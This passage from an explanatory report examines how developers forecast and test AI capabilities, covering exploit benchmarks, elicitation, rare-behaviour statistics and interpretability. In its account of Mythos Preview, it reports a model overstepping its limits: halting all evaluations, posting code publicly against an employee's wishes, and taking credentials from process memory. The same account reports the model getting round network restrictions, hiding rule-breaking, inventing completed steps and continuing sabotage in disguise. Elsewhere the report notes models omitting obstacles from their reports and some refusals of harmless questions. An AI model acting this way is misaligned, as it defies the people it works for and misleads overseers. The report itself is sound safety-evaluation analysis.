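| Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser (Carlini and colleagues) | 2, in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Worst failure caused in open-source programs, on a scale of 1 to 5 (Carlini and colleagues) | Level 3, once | Level 5, ten times |
| Reproducing known flaws from a description (Anthropic) | 67% | 83% |
| Average steps completed in a simulated 32-step attack (AISI) | 16 | 22 |
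| Simulated attack completed (AISI) | Never | 3 of 10 attempts |

In the Firefox test, both models worked on a copy of part of the browser without its sandbox, the barrier that normally contains such attacks. The 181 figure for Mythos Preview counts successes, not different flaws. In a 250-attempt version of the test, which may not be the run that produced the 181, Anthropic found that almost every success used the same two flaws. Mythos Preview could exploit four flaws in total, and Opus 4.6 could exploit one, unreliably.

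The two models' scores are closest on tests that give credit for smaller pieces of work. The p^10 calculation predicts this, because an exploit is a chain of steps and an incomplete one earns no credit. Opus 4.6's near-zero score was therefore weak evidence that its successor would also fail.

Changing the metric does not explain every jump in capability, however. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure how well models write exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI found less evidence of a jump in finding flaws. Companies reported far more flaws after they got access to the model, but they were also spending much more to look for them, and earlier models were already good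 at finding them. In curl, which had already been heavily checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

### Unintended or unforeseeable?

By Anthropic's account, the ability to write exploits was unintended, though several of its own publications suggest that it was not a complete surprise. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (October 2025) already described the models' ability to find and exploit flaws as a byproduct of making generally useful assistants. By then, Anthropic had assigned researchers to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and patching flaws. They deliberately left out work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation.

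In a March 2026 post about the Firefox work, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, but that this gap was unlikely to last very long given the rate of progress. The forecast looks correct, but Anthropic made it only a month before the announcement and may have been describing something it had already begun to see. According to the system card, Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February. The October publication is better evidence of foresight because it came months earlier, although it gave no date or level of skill.

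There was also a technical reason to expect the skill. Repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require understanding how the program fails and what input triggers the failure. Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that made the model better at patching also made it better at exploiting. A developer that trains a model heavily for coding, reasoning and long independent work should expect it to gain some skill at attacking software, even if the developer doesn't want it to.

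It was far harder to predict how skilled models would become, and when. AISI measures how long a human expert would need for the security tasks that models complete with 80% reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the agency estimated in November 2025 that this time was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not say whether they marked a new, faster trend. Its tests had also become too easy to measure the two models properly.

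Anthropic did get some warning during training, when early signs suggested that the model had very strong general abilities, though they did not concern exploits in particular. The company was worried enough to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use the model widely. Its combined index of benchmark scores later showed its progress speeding up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where it placed the start of the change. Anthropic attributes the acceleration to specific advances by its human researchers, and says it cannot publish the details. It knew about those advances while outsiders were still extending the old trend.

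Even a forecast for a specific model can go out of date before release. The first version that AISI tested could not complete the institute's second simulated attack, which targeted an industrial control network. A later version of the same model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and its success rate on the 32-step attack rose from 3 of 10 to 6 of 10.

On this evidence, Anthropic could foresee that its models would get better at exploiting software, but not that one of them would be this good by April 2026. This does not settle whether the skill would count as "reasonably foreseeable" in law. A developer could have prepared for the skill without knowing when it would appear, for example by testing for it repeatedly during training and deciding beforehand what result would stop a release.

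Computer security capabilities are relatively easy to predict because companies and governments have tracked them closely for years with many tests. Few developers track how their models rank job applicants nearly as carefully. A developer that did could run the same paired CVs through each new model and extrapolate the trend. But *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reports that bias reversed between model generations, which suggests that the extrapolation could be wrong about which group the next model will favour.

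## Can testing reveal everything a finished model can do?

Testing can prove that a model has a capability, but it can never fully prove that the model lacks one. Once a model is finished, its developer can give it a task and look at the result instead of forecasting from smaller or older models. But if the model fails, the developer knows only that it failed with the prompt, tools and computing time used in that test.

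A model has a capability if it can perform the task under some achievable conditions, so one success is enough to show that the capability exists. To rule a capability out, a developer would have to test the model under every set of conditions that a user could create, including some that depend on techniques nobody has invented yet.

### Why a failed test proves so little

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large language models solve many more reasoning problems if the worked examples in the prompt include the intermediate steps. A few months later, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the score of a later version of GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic problems from about 18% to 79%, with no change to the model itself. The original GPT-3 had less training and may have gained less.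 Still, a developer could have tested its model's arithmetic carefully in 2020, honestly reported a weakness, and been wrong about what users would get the same model to do two years later.

Test results are sometimes wrong because of grading errors. Anthropic found that its grading of the Cybench security challenges had marked some successful solutions as incorrect, so its corrected scores may differ from those it published earlier.

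A model can also fail a test because it works on the wrong part of the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better in a version of Anthropic's Firefox test that left out the two flaws Mythos Preview had used in almost every success, although removing them should have made the test harder. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic's evaluators suspected that Sonnet 4.6 had correctly picked out the two best flaws but could not finish an exploit for either. Without them, it explored the other flaws more thoroughly. An evaluator who had run only the original test would have underestimated the model.

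### The levers of elicitation

Evaluators try to avoid such underestimates through better elicitation. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how the British agency does this and lists several of the usual techniques. With some common additions, an evaluator can:

- rewrite the prompt, for example to make the model plan first or split the task into parts
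- include a few worked examples
- give the model tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or access to the internet
- build a scaffold, which is software that runs the model in a loop, returns the results of its actions to it, and may have several copies criticise each other's work
- allow more computing time, so that the model can write out longer reasoning before it answers
- let the model try many times and keep the best attempt
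- fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the task or training away its refusals.

The AI Security Institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times the computation would have. A developer that knows exactly how much computation it used can therefore still be badly wrong about what the model can do.

A model's test score can depend heavily on the setup. In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a model plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

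ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives more detail on the previous version, which ARC Prize tested in September. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it grows long. Neither change gives the model any information about the games.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | GPT-6 Astra, adapted setup |
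|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard setup, extra reasoning raised the score by 24 percentage points. But the adapted setup reached 98.4% at medium effort and cost less to run, which suggests that computing time was not the main obstacle. Neither column gives the model's definitive score. A customer whose software discards the model's reasoning after each request may get results closer to the left-hand column, so a developer that published only the right-hand column would mislead that customer unless it also described the setup.

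Repeated attempts can turn a capability that looks negligible into a dependable one. Suppose a model writes a working exploit in 2% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

This calculation assumes that every attempt at a task has the same 2% chance of success. A model that always solves two tasks out of 100 and never solves the others also averages 2%, but more attempts would not raise its score. Evaluators therefore need success rates for individual tasks as well as the average. Repeated attempts are also useful only if the user can recognise a success. An attacker can run an exploit and see whether it works, but a recruiter with 100 different rankings of the same applicants has no easy way to find the best one.

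Developers vary widely in what they report about elicitation. The Future of Life Institute compared eight of them and found that Anthropic had reported results for up to five attempts on some biology questions, OpenAI for 12 attempts on some security challenges, and Google DeepMind for between 10 and 50. A model with a 2% success rate would succeed at least once in five attempts only 10% of the time, and in 50 attempts 64% of the time. For the models of Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the institute found no mention of elicitation methods at all. Those companies may have done the work without describing it, but then a reader cannot tell what a low score from them means. (The EU's Code of Practice commits its signatories to state-of-the-art elicitation when they evaluate the riskiest models.)

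Anthropic and OpenAI also test "helpful-only" variants, which lack the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. Without such a variant, an evaluator may mistake a refusal for an inability. That mistake matters most for models whose parameters anyone can download, since users can fine-tune them to remove the refusals.

Fine-tuning makes it difficult to say where elicitation should stop. With enough extra training, an evaluator may teach a model a new skill instead of uncovering one it already had. It is also difficult to say how much computing time is enough, because no test budget can guarantee that a larger one would find nothing more. When outside testers tried Mythos Preview on simulated cyberattacks, its performance was still improving when it reached the token limit, so Anthropic describes those results as a lower bound.

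The AI Security Institute deals with this partly by modelling attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. A developer could do the same for ordinary customers. It could reasonably expect a firm with a dozen employees to write good prompts, add examples and connect common tools, but would have much less reason to expect the firm to spend months on fine-tuning.

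### How often does something have to happen before a test finds it?

Developers also need to know about behaviour that a model shows only rarely. A test can miss it even if evaluators choose the right kind of request and the right setup, because a model usually gives different answers to the same request.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and the behaviour never occurs. If its true probability in each test is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. At any higher rate, the behaviour would appear at least once in more than 95% of such sets of 10,000 tests, so statisticians call 3 in 10,000 the 95% upper bound. For other numbers of tests, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of tests.

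| Independent tests without an event | 95% upper bound on the rate | Average number of events at that rate in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

So a clean result in 10,000 tests is compatible with 30,000 events in 100 million uses. It is also compatible with none.

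OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a zero of this kind. OpenAI tested whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. That is clearly a large improvement, but the remaining uncertainty depends on the number of independent tests. Fifty tests would leave an upper bound of about 6% on the true rate, and 5,000 would leave a bound of 0.06%.

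The calculation assumes that the tests are independent random draws from the requests that users will send. Developers can rarely meet this condition before release, because they do not have the future requests and users change their habits as they learn what the model is good at. Attackers also search for requests that work. Test cases tend to resemble each other, too. For example, Tan and colleagues made 4,000 variants of 100 CVs. If all the variants of a CV tend to produce the same result, a set like that may carry little more information than 100 independent tests. The bound for 100 clean tests is 3%, compared with 0.075% for 4,000.

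Testing a model with one answer per request can miss most of the requests that it sometimes answers harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small safety-trained models, without trying to bypass the safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took one answer to each, but at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when they took 10,000 answers to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the best of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

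These figures depend on an automated judge, which rated more than three million answers per model. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of the requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer even if none had. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

### Estimating rare behaviour from small tests

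Few developers can generate 10,000 answers to every request. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a method for extrapolating from a smaller test. For each request, the method measures the *elicitation probability*, which is the probability that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. A request that the model has refused a hundred times in a row may still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities.

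Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues use a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large observations. Under fairly general conditions, the far end of many distributions takes one of a few standard shapes. For the shape they expect here,

log(1/n) = a·ψ + b, where ψ = −log(−log Q(n)).

They estimate the constants a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. The formula implies that each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor.

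In a hypothetical test of 1,000 requests, one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 6.9 and 4.6, so the factor for each tenfold increase in the number of requests is two thirds. Two more increases give 3.1 and 2.0, or probabilities of 4.6% and 13%. Even the worst requests in the test usually get a safe answer, but the formula predicts that one request in 100,000 will produce the unwanted behaviour about one time in eight.

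Jones and colleagues tried this with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, on two Claude models and their base versions. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability that any single request among 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit the instructions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some missed by far more, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. A simpler method had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

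The researchers took their test requests and their simulated deployment requests from the same source, and their simulated attackers, unlike real ones, did not learn from failed attempts. Jones and colleagues suggest that data from a trial with real users can partly correct for the difference between test and deployment, although it can't correct for changes over time.

Angell and colleagues try to reduce the computation needed to measure each probability. They add a vector to the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then sample from this altered model. To correct for the alteration, they weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*.

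For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to some request once in 10,000 times, and the altered model does so 20% of the time. In 500 samples from the original model, an evaluator would probably see no harmful answers. The altered model would produce about 100, with an average weight of 1/2,000. Those weights add to 0.05, and dividing by the 500 samples gives the correct estimate of 1 in 10,000. In the researchers' tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple counting.

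It can still go wrong if the altered model rarely gives some kind of harmful answer that the original would give, since the samples may include none. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the two models and by switching back to the original partway through an answer. They also found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the next. Like Jones and colleagues, they use extreme value theory to extend their results to untested requests.

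The developer could use importance sampling, but the small firm with the CV tool could not, because the method requires control over the model's internals. But both methods start from a behaviour that somebody has already named and can recognise automatically, so neither would reveal a problem that nobody had thought to look for.

### What appeared only after testing

Anthropic's testing of Mythos Preview shows how a serious effort can still miss important behaviour. In a 24-hour review before wide internal use, specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests from Anthropic's staff in one, and in another tried to get the model to steal its own parameters, which it refused to do. They found no sign of a coherent harmful goal and recommended going ahead, although they noticed that the model sometimes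 invented steps it had not completed.

Anthropic later acknowledged that this review had not caught the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only as the company monitored the model's use by its staff. It recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions:

- A researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, and it stopped every similar evaluation that anyone at the company was running, despite specific warnings to be careful.
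- While preparing a piece of code for an employee, the model posted it on a public website against the employee's wishes.
- In several cases it found passwords or other credentials by searching the memory of running programs, and so reached resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld.

The company already knew about most of the skills involved, but it was surprised that the model used them without being asked. The incidents therefore taught it more about the model's propensities than about its capabilities.

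Anthropic gives several reasons why the review missed them. The automated tester could not easily imitate very long working sessions, where much of this behaviour occurred. For safety, the company had restricted the model to a small group, which could not give it as wide a variety of tasks as the whole staff later did. The short deadline encouraged people to look for blatant failures. The worst behaviours were also rare. Attempts to get round restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the model's monitored outputs, and clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. At a rate of one in a million, even 100,000 realistic test transcripts would have less than a 10% chance of containing a single case.

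There had been some hints during training, when the model tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes, usually to download data that would shorten its task. Anthropic was concerned about signs like this but did not know how they would carry over to real work. It changed the training several times in response to the incidents. It has not seen the same severe behaviour in the final version, though it says the tendencies do not appear completely gone.

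A test's starting point can also change its results. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) discusses tests by AISI in which Mythos Preview did not sabotage research of its own accord. When AISI gave it a transcript in which sabotage was already under way, it continued at twice the rate of its predecessors and often disguised what it was doing. A developer that ran only tests without such a transcript would have had no sabotage to report. Some models also show signs of recognising that they are being tested, so their good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

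Verma and Tkeshelashvili, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, conclude that testing before deployment is still necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. They would rely more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, handling incidents and repeatedly renewing permission to operate. The Mythos Preview incidents support this. They also show that a stage can come before general release, because Anthropic found the behaviour when its own employees used the model and published it on the day it announced the model. A company with 20 employees would have learned much less this way.

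Such discoveries continued after that model. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report with further examples of unintended actions, which the company observed in both evaluations and its internal use of Claude.

### Does inspecting the network close the gap?

A developer can read every number in its model. If it could also work out what those numbers mean, it might find capabilities without having to guess the right test. Researchers in *interpretability* try to do this. When a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. The researchers try to find out what information the activations contain and how the model uses it.

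A full explanation of how foundation models work is still far off. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the home page of its interpretability research, states that "nobody really knows how they work internally". When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model was impressive, but that without a clearer idea of how it worked he felt less confident about what it could and could not do.

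Partial understanding is already useful, though. Anthropic examined the cases in which early versions of Mythos Preview hid that they had broken a rule, and found internal activity associated with concealment and strategic manipulation, even where the model's written reasoning was ambiguous. This helped the company distinguish deception from clumsiness. Karvonen and Marks also used such understanding to reduce hiring bias by making changes inside models.

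Newer tools turn activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which researchers train one copy of the model they are studying to describe an activation in words, and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the description must have preserved much of the information. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave, and agents with this tool did better than those without it.

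The descriptions can include what the model has inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation. For the CV tool, a developer could perhaps use the method to check whether the model infers an applicant's gender from hobbies. That alone would not show whether the inference affected the ranking, but the developer could test this by changing the internal pattern and seeing whether the ranking changed. The descriptions may also be wrong, because training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

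A more basic limit is that activations exist only while the model is processing an input. By reading them, researchers can learn much more from a test than the final answer shows, and may find a problem that has not yet affected the answer. But they cannot learn what the model would do with an input nobody has tried. They would need a general account of the network's mechanisms to predict that.

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to understand neural networks fully. Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help to make advanced AI safe. Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its team had long sought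 a full understanding of neural networks by taking them apart into interpretable components, but over the past year had turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey is still interested in the internals, partly because they matter more as models improve and increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. After a model causes an incident, investigators also need to know why it acted as it did. Lindsey says that complete explanations have proved difficult, but that translating internal activity into text is proving workable. Anthropic now bases some of its monitoring on tools that do this, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary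 line of defence.

Some researchers doubt that full understanding is so distant. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Many researchers came to believe this partly because a famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If they are right, researchers have to untangle the concepts before they can study anything else. Cammarata traces much of the apparent tangle in that model to flaws in its architecture and to weak tools. He reports that with ordinary improvements to the architecture, at least 99% of the neurons in the model's last layer are easy to interpret. He also says that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

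Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is correct, it would remove one of the main obstacles to a general account. Researchers would still have to work out what huge numbers of neurons do together on a task such as ranking applicants, and then find the capabilities nobody had thought to ask about. For now, developers can use inspection to learn more from their tests, but not to replace them.

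### What good testing does establish

A successful demonstration is very strong evidence that a model has a capability. Once Mythos Preview had written working exploits, people could know it had that ability without understanding its internals, and no later failure would have disproved it. Tests can reveal harmful tendencies in the same way. If a developer changes only the name on a set of CVs and the model's ranking repeatedly shifts in favour of men, the developer has found a bias, even if it cannot explain the cause.

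A model's failure at a task becomes informative when the evaluators have tried hard to prevent it. The AI Security Institute has its researchers run a pilot study, choose a suitable baseline, and make sure that answers have not leaked into the material they use to tune prompts. They look for egregious failures they can fix, such as a model misusing its tools, and they report both the techniques that helped and those that did not. If the model still cannot do the task, a user with less skill and computing power will probably not succeed with it either, at least until someone finds a better technique.

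Tests can also show how models or versions compare, provided the conditions are the same and the sample is large enough. A small sample can rank them in the wrong order. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more requests than Qwen after 1,000 answers to each.

Specific results are the most useful to the small firm. Suppose the developer draws 10,000 pairs of CVs independently from applications for office jobs in Germany. The CVs in each pair differ only in the applicant's name, and the model always gives both the same score. The firm then has good evidence that, for this version, this prompt and this kind of application, changing the name alters the score less than about 3 times in 10,000. The firm would need another test to learn how the model treats career gaps, or applications for nursing jobs in Finland.

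## How well do developers know what their models cannot do?

Developers can measure how often a model fails a particular test, but they cannot turn the results into a fixed list of things it cannot do. The failure rate changes with the question, the settings and the software around the model.

No test can prove that a model will never manage a task, so a developer can usually claim only that the model fails at some rate, such as 3% of the time. That figure means little unless the developer also reports which questions, model version and settings it tested. Whether 3% is a serious limitation also depends on how the model is used. It may not matter to a recruiter who wants ideas for interview questions, but it matters a lot to applicants if the recruiter uses the model to reject them.

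### Ceiling and floor

A model's *ceiling* is what it can do at least once in several tries, and its *floor* is what it does every time. Most benchmarks report the ceiling or the result of a single try. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google measured the floor on questions that most people find easy. They started from social media posts in which users showed new models making elementary mistakes, then wrote similar questions of their own. So users had noticed these kinds of failure before the researchers tested for them systematically.

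The 544 questions form 136 families of four. Questions in the same family need the same skill and differ only in details such as names or layout. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam rising from them. At least three out of four people solved the original question in each family without a calculator or the internet. Each of 18 models then answered every question six times.

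If a model gets c of its six answers right, the chance that four of them, picked at random, are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. A model with five correct answers out of six scores 83% for a single try but only 5/15, or 33%, for consistency. To get the floor for a family, the researchers multiply the consistency scores of its four questions, which gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

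The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. In every family, they got at least one of 16 answers right, so their ceiling was 100%. Their floor averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

If a model with a 97% success rate made its mistakes at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models did better than this because their mistakes cluster on the same questions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on a single try and 97.5% when four answers to the same question all had to be right, so it got nearly every question either right every time or wrong every time. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, dropped from 74.8% to 60.9%, so many of its failures were on questions it sometimes got right.

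A developer can discover a consistent failure with a single try, but only if it asks a question that exposes the failure. In one family of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. Only 11 of the 324 answers to the other three were wrong. A developer that tested only those three would have concluded that its model had the skill.

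Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail these tasks, it is rarely because they lack the capability. This conclusion depends on a generous definition of capability, since one correct answer to any of the four questions is enough to reach the ceiling. Someone who needs the answer to the one question a model always gets wrong would reasonably say that the model can't answer it.

The exam is good evidence that leading models still fail at some easy tasks. But the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had got wrong, so the floor of 86% is weak evidence of how often a typical user will encounter such a failure.

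### Failures that people do not expect

An AI judge classified 73% of the wrong answers as errors in visual perception, and a second judge from a different company classified 72% that way. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in an image, or miscounted objects, and many of their answers were off by one.

People had the opposite pattern. They were most accurate on the visual questions (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and following procedures (76%), where the models averaged 98%. People and models answered somewhat different questions, so only the order of their scores is comparable, but that order suggests that customers cannot guess a model's weaknesses from what they find hard themselves. A recruiter who sees a model summarise a complicated employment contract may assume that it can also read a simple bar chart of skills on a scanned CV.

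Some weaknesses depend heavily on how much reasoning the user pays for. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its floor on mathematics and procedures rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its floor on vision rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. "Unreliable at arithmetic" would therefore describe this model at low effort, while the visual weakness persists at both settings.

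### How long "cannot" stays true

In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao et al., 2025) reported that its research-level problems were "mostly unsolved" by AI. Twenty months later, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of under $3. The two sets of problems differ, but Chandra and colleagues thought theirs were on average more advanced than those in existing collections.

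The 2025 finding may still be true of the models that Chung and colleagues tested. A statement about a limitation therefore needs a date and a model version. Even then, it can become outdated if someone finds a better way to use the same model, as happened when users learned to make GPT-3 reason step by step.

A high score on one task is also weak evidence of ability on neighbouring tasks. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models could work out what follows when the theoretical conditions of a physics problem change. Without outside material, the models completed between 19% and 74% of the problems, and even with tools they still made conceptual errors and left out arguments. *PHYRD* grades the parts of a solution, whereas Chandra and colleagues checked only the final answer.

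Chandra and colleagues doubt that agents can do physics research alone. In their experience, agents are poor at recognising which problems are interesting and at switching to a simpler related problem when the original is too hard. They say they cannot quantify this. A developer may likewise have good reason to believe its model has such a weakness but have no error rate to report.

### The software around the model

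Customers never use a model entirely on its own. It comes with instructions, tools and filters, and these can remove limitations or create them. The setup had a large effect on GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores, for example, and the physics problems provide a smaller case. With web search, GPT-6 Astra solved 49. Without it, the model solved 46 and wrongly rejected two of the others as impossible. But web search led Claude Opus 5.5 into a mistake on one problem, where it copied starting values from a related paper instead of using the ones in the question. It did not make this mistake offline. (Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once per setup, so small differences in the totals may be chance.)

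Safety filters can also cause failures. In Humanity's First Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer harmless questions 1.6% of the time. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures, which lowered the model's floor from 67.4% to 63.0%.

A model's failures also depend on its instructions. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions, but a company that builds its own software on the models does not automatically get those instructions. If the small firm's tool could not open an applicant's CV, the model might rank the remaining applicants without mentioning the missing one. Such omissions are especially harmful because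 they hide other failures from the user. The firm would benefit from knowing about the problem and the wording OpenAI uses to reduce it.

A dispute over voting information shows how hard it can be to tell whose limitation a test has measured. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that, in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained an error that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error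 or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

In its response to NPR for McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), Anthropic pointed out that the researchers had sent some of their questions through the developer interface, which companies use to connect their software to Claude, and that some safeguards may not have been active there. The nonprofit said it had compared answers from the developer interface and the website and found them similar. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, describes this comparison as internal.

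Both statements could be true, since missing safeguards need not change the answers much. The objection matters to voters who use Claude's website, because they need to know the error rate there. It matters less to a downstream provider, such as a company building a voter guide on Claude, which needs the error rate for the developer interface its product will use.

Meta made a similar objection when testers found errors in its model's answers about elections. Its spokesman told Fortune (2024) that the results were "meaningless" because the test did not match how people normally use a chatbot. He said that developers who build on the model should read Meta's guide to responsible use, but he was not sure whether the guide covered elections. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, the guide did not mention them.

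Anthropic told Fortune at the time that it did not train its model often enough to give it real-time information about elections. Web search can fill this gap, but it also brings in errors from the sources it finds. In October 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) described a Washington Post test in which six chatbots made more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the United States. The chatbots failed to identify the congressional district 48% of the time. Many of the errors in the guides came from websites that also appeared to contain AI-generated text. The 48% figure is consistent with the nonprofit's 13.9%, because making a complete guide for an address is a different task from answering a single question about voting rules.

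### Mistakes in the measurements

The accuracy of a measured error rate depends on the accuracy of the answer key. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong. They then consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems and found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. After the physicists corrected these, all of those answers turned out to be right. Without this check, the researchers would have reported a limitation that the model did not have.

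Well-known benchmarks have the same problem. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions, and found that 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that solved all 99 problems correctly would score about 84% against the benchmark's answer key. The review covered only questions that require several steps of reasoning, so the share of faulty answers may be lower elsewhere in the benchmark.

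Even easy questions are hard to write well. Kelly and colleagues threw out 115 of the 251 question families that people could solve because of problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and variants that changed the task.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key distort results more as models improve. Suppose 2% of the reference answers are wrong. Those errors can account for at most two of the 40 percentage points lost by a model that scores 60%, but they could account for two of the three points lost by a model that scores 97%. Most of the stronger model's apparent failures could therefore be correct answers marked wrong.

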